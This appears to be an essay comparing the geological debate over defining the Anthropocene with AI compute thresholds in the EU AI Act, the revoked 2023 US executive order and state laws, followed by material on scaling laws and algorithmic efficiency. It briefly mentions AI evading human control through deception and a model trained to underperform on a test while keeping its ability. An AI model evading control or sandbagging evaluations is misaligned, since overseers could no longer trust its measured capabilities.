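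The argument over the word "event" is the weaker part of this reply. Waters and colleagues admit that geologists use the word very loosely, and the Great Oxidation Event had its name long before anyone compared it with the Anthropocene. Their stronger point is that a slow and uneven process can contain fast, worldwide signals, which remain in the sediment whether geologists call the process an event or an episode.

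### A level line through uneven change

The AWG's main answer to the diachrony objection is that it would apply to the rest of the time scale too. Every golden spike defines an isochronous surface, and the changes around that surface are usually diachronous. Zalasiewicz (2021), whose many co-authors include Gibbard and Ellis, describes a boundary as a "time reference surface", which geologists use to put complicated and diachronous changes in order. Historians use dates in much the same way when they compare which countries had railways in 1850, without supposing that railways began everywhere that year.

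On this view, whether a deposit belongs to the Anthropocene depends on its age, regardless of whether people made it. A Roman road lies in the Holocene, and ash from a volcano that erupted in 1980 would lie in the Anthropocene. Zalasiewicz and his co-authors also explain why none of the candidate sites was in the kind of human-made ground that Edgeworth had studied. Such ground builds up irregularly and is disturbed by later digging, whereas lakes, corals and ice can add layers year after year. The AWG never planned to trace the base of human-made ground, so that surface did not need to be the same age everywhere.

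Even the sharpest boundary on the geological time scale marks a change that was spread over time. The golden spike at El Kef in Tunisia marks the arrival of debris from the asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago. Debris landed near the crater hours or days before it reached Tunisia. Dust cooled the planet over the following years, plants took centuries to recolonise the land, and life took millions of years to recover. Geologists put all the impact debris in the younger unit, even the debris inside the crater. A delay of hours or days is negligible over 66 million years, but it means that no boundary meets a strict demand for simultaneous change.

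If the AWG is right about this, diachrony alone cannot disqualify a boundary. The reply still depends on the usual condition that geologists can trace the level, which requires a signal of about the same age in many places. Geologists have ratified several boundaries that date from the past 12,000 years, and these differ in how well they meet this condition.

### The base of the Holocene

The Holocene's golden spike is in a core from the North Greenland ice sheet, at the first signs of warming after the last cold spell of the ice age. The clearest signal is a quantity called deuterium excess, which geochemists calculate from the heavy hydrogen (deuterium, D) and heavy oxygen (¹⁸O) in the ice:

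d = δD − 8 × δ¹⁸O

Each δ gives the amount of the heavy isotope relative to a standard, in parts per thousand. The result, d, depends largely on conditions where the water evaporated from the sea before falling as snow in Greenland. At the Holocene's base, d drops by two or three parts per thousand within one to three years, which suggests that the source of Greenland's snow changed abruptly. Oxygen isotopes, dust and the thickness of the yearly layers shift more gradually over the following decades. Researchers counted those layers to date the base to 11,700 years before AD 2000, give or take 99 years.

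Waters and colleagues describe the planet as a whole warming by about 3°C over roughly 7,000 years, not three, and at different times in different places. Carbon dioxide rose by about 80 parts per million over some 6,000 years. During the ice age, warm periods in Antarctic ice often match cold ones in Greenland. This record contains no single moment when the ice age ended everywhere that could serve as a boundary.

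The Holocene boundary still works because geologists have other ways to find the level. Around the North Atlantic, they can use two layers of volcanic ash, which fell 12,171 and 10,347 years before AD 2000. In a lake bed that contains both, the base of the Holocene must lie between them, nearer to the older one if the mud built up steadily. Radiocarbon dates and pollen can narrow it down further. The Holocene is therefore a good precedent for the AWG, as its spike is placed at a signal that lasted only a few years in the middle of a long, uneven change.

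### The Meghalayan boundary

The Holocene's latest subdivision, the Meghalayan, is a harder case. Its spike is in a stalagmite from Mawmluh Cave, in the Indian state of Meghalaya. Stalagmites grow from dripping water and preserve the oxygen isotopes of the rain above. In this one, the oxygen becomes heavier for a short interval, a sign of a weaker monsoon. Waters and colleagues explain that the boundary is midway between the start of this shift and the point where it intensifies. It dates to 4,250 years before AD 2000, or 4,200 years before 1950, the year from which geologists usually count back. This is why the shift is called the "4.2 ka event", where "ka" means thousands of years.

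The geologists who chose this level associated it with a drought that affected many low and middle latitudes for two or three centuries and disrupted several societies. Even sympathetic accounts describe a complicated pattern. Waters and his co-authors note that some regions became wetter and that glaciers advanced in the far north. Around the Mediterranean, the changes date from anywhere between 4,300 and 3,800 years ago and may have been several climate swings instead of one dry period.

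Other researchers doubt that there was a worldwide event. Ön, Greaves and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Bayesian test for the 4.2 ka BP abrupt climatic change event* that the boundary became official while studies were still reaching opposite conclusions. They add that even the records said to support the event differ in their timing.

In *The 4.2 ka event is not remarkable*, McKay, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, using 1,142 sets of data about past climates. McKay gave the new boundary as one reason for investigating the event, according to *'Not remarkable'*, a Northern Arizona University news report. Some records did show an unusual climate 4,200 years ago, but they did not group into large, coherent regions. The team found other significant departures between 1,600 and 1,000 years ago, which tree rings also show. The cooling about 8,200 years ago did stand out,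 as the University of Gdańsk's *Nature Communications publication* (2024) notes. That article, from the department of one of McKay's co-authors, suggests that the present division of the Holocene may need another look.

A global survey could miss an event that was strong mainly in monsoon Asia, where the spike is. James (2025), in *Regime Shifts in Holocene Paleohydrology as Recorded by Asian Speleothems*, looked for such an event in 14 well-dated cave records from the region and found no coherent shift at the right time with any of three statistical methods. Xing (2026), in *Precipitation Reconstruction in the Asian Monsoon Region During the 4.2 ka Event*, found a centuries-long pattern of drought in northern China and South Asia and wetter conditions in southern China, but most of these changes were within the Holocene's natural range. Together, the three studies suggest that a single global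 megadrought is unlikely, but they don't rule out serious regional droughts.

The boundary 8,236 years ago has a brief primary marker distinct from the climate event around it, which the Meghalayan lacks. The climate event was a cooling that lasted 400 to 600 years and reached most of the world. The marker is a double peak of acid in Greenland ice, probably from an Icelandic eruption, and it covers two or three years at most, so geologists can trace the level precisely around the North Atlantic. The Meghalayan's main guide is its climate event, a drought. If the drought was patchy and differed in timing, geologists can still find the right level by radiocarbon dating, but they are then relying on a date, with little help from the drought.

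The Meghalayan gives the AWG a precedent, though the AWG may not want to rely on it. The ICS approved a boundary based on a signal much less uniform than plutonium, and the IUGS ratified it, so neither body can easily reject the Anthropocene for being uneven. But a critic could reply that the Meghalayan was a mistake, or that a stage, the lowest rank on the time scale, needs less support than an epoch. Under the ten-year rule for ratified boundaries, nobody can formally propose changing the Meghalayan boundary before 2028.

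### Can a golden spike be wrong?

Witteveen thinks that a golden spike is a convention, so the boundary it defines cannot be in the wrong place. He would therefore not say that McKay and his colleagues found the Meghalayan boundary to be misplaced.

He makes the point by comparing golden spikes with the kilogram. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept at Sèvres, near Paris. Over the decades, comparisons with its copies suggested that the cylinder was losing a tiny amount of mass. In *Understanding Scientific Types*, Bokulich develops a general theory of such standards, including golden spikes and the specimens that fix species' names. According to Witteveen, she concludes that the cylinder no longer weighed exactly one kilogram, and that a golden spike can similarly turn out not to be at its own boundary.

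Witteveen disagrees. He argues that as long as the definition stood, the cylinder weighed one kilogram whatever happened to it, though physicists could still find that it had become a poor standard and replace it. He calls such standards "infallible but defeasible". For the Meghalayan, this means that no climate record can show that the age really began at some other time. A record can only show that geologists have trouble tracing the boundary or that it marks little of interest, and either could be a reason to replace it.

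Geologists disagreed about this when they adopted golden spikes. Hollis Hedberg, an American geologist who championed them, thought people divide up the rock record for much the same reason they cut up meat before eating it. His opponent Norman Newell wanted boundaries at real events, above all mass extinctions. Newell thought it was premature to fix boundaries by agreement, and that geologists should keep arguing about where they lay, as scientists do about other facts. He and others suggested a looser system, borrowed from biology, in which a reference section would carry the name of a unit without settling its limits. The ICS adopted Hedberg's approach, but the American geologist Spencer Lucas has recently revived the objection, calling boundaries set by committee at uneventful levels "inherently not scientific".

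The diachrony objection is much stronger if Newell was right that a boundary should be a natural break. On that view, if human influence grew gradually and unevenly, there is no single break to find, and a line at 1952 misdescribes what happened. The University of Vienna's *Starting Dates* gives this reasoning in its summary of the debate: if human influence increased gradually, "no real starting point can be defined". Hedberg could have accepted that the increase was gradual and still drawn a line, because he saw a line as a tool that did not have to match a break.

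The AWG drew on both traditions. It followed Hedberg's method, marking the boundary at one point in one core. But its members also argued that the Earth had changed to a new state around 1950, which is closer to the kind of reason Newell wanted. They needed this second argument to show that the line was worth drawing, because a convention that can't be false can still be useless. Hedberg himself wanted units that everyone could use "with the same sense and scope".

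### Drawing the line and naming it

On technical grounds, the Anthropocene is a good candidate for a single surface, because plutonium rises at nearly the same time at widely separated sites. But whether that surface marks what people want "Anthropocene" to mean depends on the purpose of the term, which geologists can't settle by collecting better cores.

The critics themselves distinguished whether geologists could define an epoch from whether they *should*. In *The Anthropocene serves science better as an event, rather than an epoch*, a one-page reply to Head's article in the same issue, Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2022) complain that the AWG had spent years arguing that an epoch was possible. On whether geologists should define one, they answer "We think not." They write that most people use "Anthropocene" for a time when human activities play a significant part in the workings of the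 Earth. Geologists do not own the word, they add, and scholars and the public would get "an unwelcome surprise" if geologists voted that it meant the time since the 1950s.

Witteveen describes a case from zoology that suggests how such a surprise might go. In 2002, genetic work split an Australian freshwater crayfish, the marron, into two species. One lived only in the upper part of a single river, and the other was common and had spread as far as Chile and China. The specimen that carried the scientific name had come from that river, so the rare species kept the name and the common one needed a new one. Fisheries researchers, who had always used the old name for the common species, asked the international naming commission to switch them. The commission refused, and one member thought the new usage was "simply a matter of getting used to". A formal Anthropocene would likewise have given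 a familiar word a narrower meaning than many of its users had in mind.

The AWG did not think that others would have to give up their own meanings of "Anthropocene". In *A General Introduction to the Anthropocene*, the opening of their book, its members call their interpretation "non-exclusive" and point out that many words have several meanings, such as "mantle", which is not only a layer of the Earth. This is a reasonable answer, since the ICS has no authority over historians or anthropologists. But an official definition would have appeared on the chart that textbooks copy, and could easily have come to look like the correct one. Edwards and her co-authors say that the broad meaning is "by far the more common usage", but they give no figures, and the confusion they expect is also only a prediction.

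The two meanings are useful for different work. With a fixed start, geologists can compare rates of change. Carbon dioxide has risen by more than 104 parts per million in the about 70 years since the mid-twentieth century, over a hundred times faster than at the end of the last ice age. Researchers who treat the Anthropocene as an event have no agreed interval for that calculation. An archaeologist who studies the first farmers has little use for a period that begins in 1952, because all the evidence is older. Edwards and colleagues want a word that covers those "deep roots" and lets people in different fields work together.

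The dispute was probably largely about purpose. Gibbard and Walker, two of the three voters who explained their opposition, both signed the reply by Edwards and her co-authors, 18 months before the result. Walker had also led the work that defined the bases of the Holocene and the Meghalayan, so he can hardly have believed that uneven change rules out a golden spike. The other nine who voted no may have had more technical doubts. But the complaint that human impact began much earlier is an objection to what the AWG meant by "Anthropocene", and the AWG took that meaning from the subcommission itself. In 2009 the subcommission had asked the group to consider a unit in which human modification of natural systems "has become predominant", which is a later and narrower criterion than the start of human impact.

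## What do today's compute thresholds say, and what are they meant to mark?

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold, like the geologists who argued over the Anthropocene, have to decide what to mark. They also have to choose a number to stand for it. Most of their laws contain both a number and a description of the models it should cover, but the number does not always match the description.

### The European presumption

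The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers have extra duties for a smaller group, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test these models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The 10²⁵ figure is used to help identify the models in this group, but it is not the criterion itself.

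The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the criterion first. A model is in the group if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. The Commission's *Article 3* page defines high impact capabilities as "capabilities that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, so the bar rises as those models improve. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the phrase does not refer to a fixed level of capability.

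The EU infers a model's capabilities from compute, then uses those capabilities to infer systemic risk, its ultimate concern. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large, and it must be able to spread through the products built on the model.

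Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. A legal presumption stands until someone produces good enough evidence against it. Exceeding the threshold therefore doesn't prove that a model has these capabilities, but it leaves the developer to prove that the model lacks them.

Under *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, "cumulative" compute includes all computation before release that is intended to improve the model's capabilities. The recital's examples are pre-training (the long first run on a very large amount of data), fine-tuning (later, usually more specialised training), and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another AI model).

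Suppose a developer is planning a model with the same size and amount of training data as Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The Commission expects the developer to estimate the total before the main training run begins, because that much computing has to be planned in advance. Once the developer knows that the model will exceed the 10²⁵ threshold, it has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. It must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because later training could push it over.

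### Exceptions in both directions

A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks despite meeting the requirement, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The guidelines suggest sending information such as benchmark results or forecasts of them, the model's size and the tools it will use. The Commission then looks for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, and takes into account how far the model's training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP.

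A developer cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards. If it has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, the Commission counts that towards the duty to reduce risk, but the model stays in the group. The duties still apply while the developer contests the presumption. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the developer, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

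This procedure can partly correct for an outdated threshold because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP would have been among the most advanced in 2023. As other models improve, the developer of a similar model can more easily argue that it no longer matches them. But developers have to argue this separately for each model, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that the drafters didn't expect many to succeed.

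The Commission can also add a model that is below the line. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if the model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. The criteria are in Annex XIII, which the site artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. There are seven:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
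- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model works and what tools it has
- reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

The law presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption covers only one of the seven criteria for designation, so a popular model isn't automatically classed as posing systemic risk. Reach and user numbers have little to do with how a developer trained the model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an earlier set of questions and answers, acknowledges that some models below the compute threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach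 or through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it gives new reasons.

The Commission can change the number. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds "when necessary", and to add benchmarks and other indicators, so that they "reflect the state of the art". It does this through a delegated act, a measure it can adopt under the existing law. The figure in the official text was still 10²⁵ on 27 July 2026.

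### The lower European figure

Before any of this applies, a model has to count as general-purpose. The Act's definition requires a model to display "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Commission thought it impractical to list those tasks, so its guidelines offer an indicative criterion. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

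The figure comes from another recital, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The guidelines describe 10²³ as typical for a model of that size. The formula C ≈ 6ND shows how much data this implies:

D ≈ 10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens

To reach the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, a one-billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Meta used for a model 405 times larger. An earlier working paper had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to a comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure tenfold after reconsidering its sample of billion-parameter models, partly because of whom it wanted to regulate. Several of the models below 10²³ came from academic groups and research non-profits that had trained them only for research, and the Commission decided that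 these models were not representative of what the Act should cover.

The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it exceeds the threshold and generates text. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is still general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

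The European Commission also uses compute as a proxy for how much a company has changed someone else's model. According to its *General FAQ*, the company takes on the duties of a developer only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The American line

The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order targeted the "dual-use foundation model", which it defined as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters and "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to perform at that level. The order's examples of such tasks included helping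 non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. As in the EU, a model still met the definition if the released product had added safeguards.

That definition lists dangers but gives no compute figures. Those are in a later section of the order, which *Training Compute Thresholds* quotes. The order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to any trained with more than 10²³ if its training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model could be dangerous in that field. Companies had to tell the government about any model above either threshold that they were training or planning to train, and to share their safety test results.

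President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The first model to pass 10²⁶, xAI's Grok 3, came out the following month, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. So no company released a model above the general threshold while the order was in force.

California still uses this number in state law. Its SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The definition, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, counts compute from the original run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts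 training a model with the intention of using that much compute.

SB 53 also has a revenue test. Its strictest duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those whose gross revenues, together with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The stated aim is to single out "well-resourced frontier developers", so the test concerns who can bear the burden of regulation rather than how dangerous a model is. Revenue is also a proxy, and not always a good one, because a young company with billions from investors could train a very large model before it had many sales.

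The EU treats compute as evidence that a model belongs to the regulated group and gives developers a procedure for rebutting it. California has no such procedure because compute is part of its definition of a frontier model, so a developer that showed its 10²⁶-FLOP model to be mediocre would still have a frontier model under the law.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives the department a goal for each one. For example, "frontier model" should apply to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must also consider whether developers can tell early and easily that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check this. It can only send recommendations to the legislature, whereas the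 European Commission can amend its threshold itself.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar compute threshold, but it also set a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and covered distilled models. These are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, which gives them much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, reports that amendments in March 2026 removed the cost minimum and the distillation provision and adopted California's language. The new definition is simpler for companies that work in both states, but it no longer explicitly covers distilled models, which can be capable yet fall below the compute threshold.

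Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. All three states have enacted their laws, which deal mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A 2026 federal executive order instead calls for classified tests of cyber capability to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

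| Rule | Number | Stated target | Effect of crossing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced" models | Presumption, which the developer can rebut |
| EU, general-purpose | 10²³ FLOP, plus language, image or video output | "Significant generality" | Indication, with exceptions both ways |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological data | Models good at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security", the economy or health | Reports to the government |
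| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ operations | In California's review clause, models "at the frontier" | Part of the definition |

The American rules count both floating-point operations and integer operations, which work on whole numbers, while the EU counts only floating-point ones. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim advised the EU to say simply "operations". Developers now mostly use floating-point arithmetic, but that could change, and under a literal reading of the EU rule, a model trained only with integers would have no floating-point operations to count.

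### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

The EU chose its threshold late in 2023, in the closed final negotiations between the European Parliament, the member governments and the Commission. *Position Paper AI Act Trilogue*, by the research group RCG, had proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁴, which it said only seven existing models exceeded. It argued that a threshold below 10²⁴ would be harder to enforce and would include models that mattered less for risk.

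By 7 December a compromise text included the 10²⁵ threshold and the annex of criteria for designating other models. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed this from the news site Euractiv, which had seen the document. Experts told Fortune (2023) that only GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was certain to qualify. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) complained that the threshold was too high, and thought it would catch GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two others.

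The Commission said at a press conference after the deal that it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, and that the rules "were not written with certain companies in mind", according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. The Commission's later questions and answers say the threshold is meant "to capture the most advanced models", and estimate that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros.

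The Act's own technical justification is brief. Recital 111 calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the threshold as an initial one. This supports counting operations but doesn't explain why the line should be at 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁴ or 3 × 10²⁵. Neither the recital nor the Commission's questions and answers name any ability that models acquire at that level. The most likely explanation is that negotiators wanted a round number near the compute used to train the best models of the day.

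Heim wrote in April 2024 that the requirements in the Biden administration's order were meant to capture future developments, and that no publicly known model had yet reached the 10²⁶ threshold, though one appeared to be over the biological threshold. The Center for Data Innovation sees "no strong technical basis" for any of these definitions. That seems fair about the exact figures, but a government that wants early notice of the next generation of models has a sensible reason to set its threshold somewhat above the compute used for current models.

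The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds is therefore weak evidence that Europe and the United States disagree about where danger begins. The European threshold was originally meant to include the leading models, while the American one was meant to give warning of their successors. The American states then adopted 10²⁶ after the first model had passed it, so their threshold now marks models already on sale.

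### The frontier or the danger

These laws define their targets in two ways. The 2023 order covered models that could do certain dangerous things. The EU's term "high-impact capabilities" and California's term "frontier" depend on how a model compares with others, although both laws are meant to prevent serious harm. The Center for Data Innovation summarises "catastrophic risk" in the state laws as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

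The choice of target affects how the threshold should change over time. If the target is a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall as more efficient training lets developers reach that level with less compute. RCG expected progress in algorithms to push its proposed 10²⁴ downwards for this reason. If the target is the frontier, the threshold should rise as the leading companies use more compute, or it will cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation, which wants to keep the number of covered models small, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

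The AI Act does not make clear whether its threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of capability or to single out the most advanced models. Article 51 gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to amend the threshold, without specifying whether to raise or lower it. Heim thinks the mention of hardware is misplaced, because better chips make 10²⁵ operations cheaper but do not make a model trained with that many operations more capable. This is right if the EU is trying to mark a level of capability. It is less convincing if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, since cheaper computing lets the leading developers use more of it to train them.

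A regulator could reasonably care about both the most advanced models and any model with dangerous abilities. New and untested abilities are likely to appear first in the most advanced models, and an ability that was dangerous there does not become harmless when a model trained with less compute acquires it. But a single compute threshold cannot track both concerns, because it would have to rise as the most advanced models use more compute and fall as dangerous abilities come to require less.

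### The case for compute as a first filter

Because the exact figures have so little support, the best defence of compute thresholds is Heim's practical argument that they work as a first filter. A filter can be wrong about some models and still be useful if it takes little effort to use, can be applied early and is hard to avoid.

Compute is a steadier measure than test scores. A benchmark can become too easy for new models within a year or two, and different benchmarks can rank the same models differently. The European Commission prefers compute for now, partly because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

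Knowing a model's training compute early matters most for security. A developer that has planned its compute can tighten security before a large run starts, whereas by the time a regulator has test results, a thief may already have copied the model. The EU's duty to notify and California's definition of a frontier developer both make use of this early figure. But it is only an estimate, and a developer may add a good deal of training later.

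Compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer who wanted to stay below a limit on test scores could train a model to do badly on that test while keeping most of its general ability. Cutting training compute to stay below a compute threshold will usually make the model less capable, and so less of a concern. Heim adds that this holds only if the methods stay the same. More efficient algorithms and distillation both weaken the argument, though New York's original definition had tried to cover distillation.

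Heim suggests that companies that rent out computing power could provide outside checks. A cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer uses without seeing the model's design or training data, so it could confirm a developer's figure without exposing the developer's secrets. So far, this is more a possibility than something the laws provide for. In the EU, the notification contains the developer's own estimate, and a developer with its own data centres has no cloud provider to confirm it.

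A run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly ten times as much as one of 10²⁵, so a high threshold also excludes most start-ups and university groups without a separate exemption. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. California's revenue test adds further protection but introduces a second proxy.

The enacted laws only partly follow Heim's design, in which crossing the threshold would trigger an evaluation instead of settling the duties. In the EU, a developer whose model crosses the threshold takes on the full set of duties unless the Commission accepts that the model is an exception. The three states use the threshold to define who is a frontier developer, without first evaluating the model. The more directly a law ties duties to the threshold, the more it relies on the first of Heim's six arguments, that training compute indicates capability and therefore risk. He called that link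 "perhaps the most controversial" part of the case.

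## Do capability and harm arrive at one level of training compute?

A compute threshold is useful only if training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. Training compute was an unusually good guide when large language models were new. Since then, developers have found several ways to get the same ability from less training, so two models with equal training compute can now differ widely in ability. Harm is even harder to predict from training compute, because it also depends on who uses a model and what the model can access.

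### Why compute predicted capability

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. Loss fell smoothly as training compute rose. For runs that divided their compute well between a bigger model and more text, the relation was close to

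L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is loss and C is training compute. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%, whether the run was small or large. Some of the paper's trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a ten-million-fold range. A developer could therefore train a few cheap models, draw a line through the results and forecast the loss of an expensive one.

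The forecast works for models built in much the same way. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) showed how much the balance between model size and training text can matter. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Its new model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the two took nearly the same compute, about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, including a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, where it scored 67.5% against Gopher's 60%.

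Loss is also only loosely related to any particular ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases where a model family performed no better than chance until it reached a certain size, then improved sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3 family began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA family needed about 10²³, five times as much, for similar arithmetic. No model they looked at beat chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences until Google's PaLM, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴. These modest abilities appeared across a hundredfold range of compute.

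In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) doubt that the jumps are real. They point out that many of the tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer, such as a sum with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit, the sudden jumps mostly turned into gradual improvement. If an ability improves gradually, it doesn't arrive at any particular level of compute, so there is no natural place for a threshold and somebody has to decide how much ability is enough.

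### More capability from the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. It rises when developers find better designs, better data or better ways to train. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe several such designs for lawyers in *Beyond FLOPs*. A "mixture of experts" model sends each piece of input through only part of its network, so it does less arithmetic per token than a conventional model of the same total size. Google DeepMind's Griffin model, which looks back at only some of the preceding text, performed about as well as conventional models trained on more than six times as many tokens.

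For models of equal size, training compute is proportional to the number of training tokens, so a sixfold cut in tokens is a sixfold cut in compute. If such a saving carried over to the largest models, a developer could bring a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP down to the EU threshold without losing capability. That is far from certain, because the Griffin results come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and improvements that help a small model do not always help a large one equally.

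To see what efficiency does to a fixed threshold, suppose that the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor r every year. The time it takes to fall tenfold is

t = log 10 ÷ log r

If r = 3, for example, then t = 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years. A capability that first appeared in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2026 could be reached with 10²⁵ FLOP by about February 2028. In California, the later model would not count as a frontier model, even though it had the same capability.

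The threefold rate is a round number, but it is close to the best-known measurement. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests, published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law with a term for time, which let them separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3).

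In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual innovations from small models to measure how much each had contributed to those efficiency gains. The earlier work implied a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. The 2025 experiments accounted for a factor of less than 10, and a survey of other innovations accounted for another factor of less than 10, for a combined factor of under 100.

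They then repeated part of the work at several scales and found that most of the missing gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. With that included, they could explain a gain of about 6,930 times at the largest scales. Developers of small models had seen much slower progress than the headline rate suggested.

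A third estimate comes from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running models that reached a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. That cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They then looked only at models that anyone can download, to reduce the effect of price competition, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a gain of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Their estimate measures the cost of using a model rather than training one, so its agreement with the earlier threefold figure is encouraging but partly a coincidence.

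| Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of range | 5.3 times | 1.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of range | 1.8 times | 3.9 years |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, largest scales | 2.2 times | 2.9 years |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, small models | under 1.5 times | over 5.5 years |
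| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, cost of use | 3 times | 2.1 years, if training follows the same rate |

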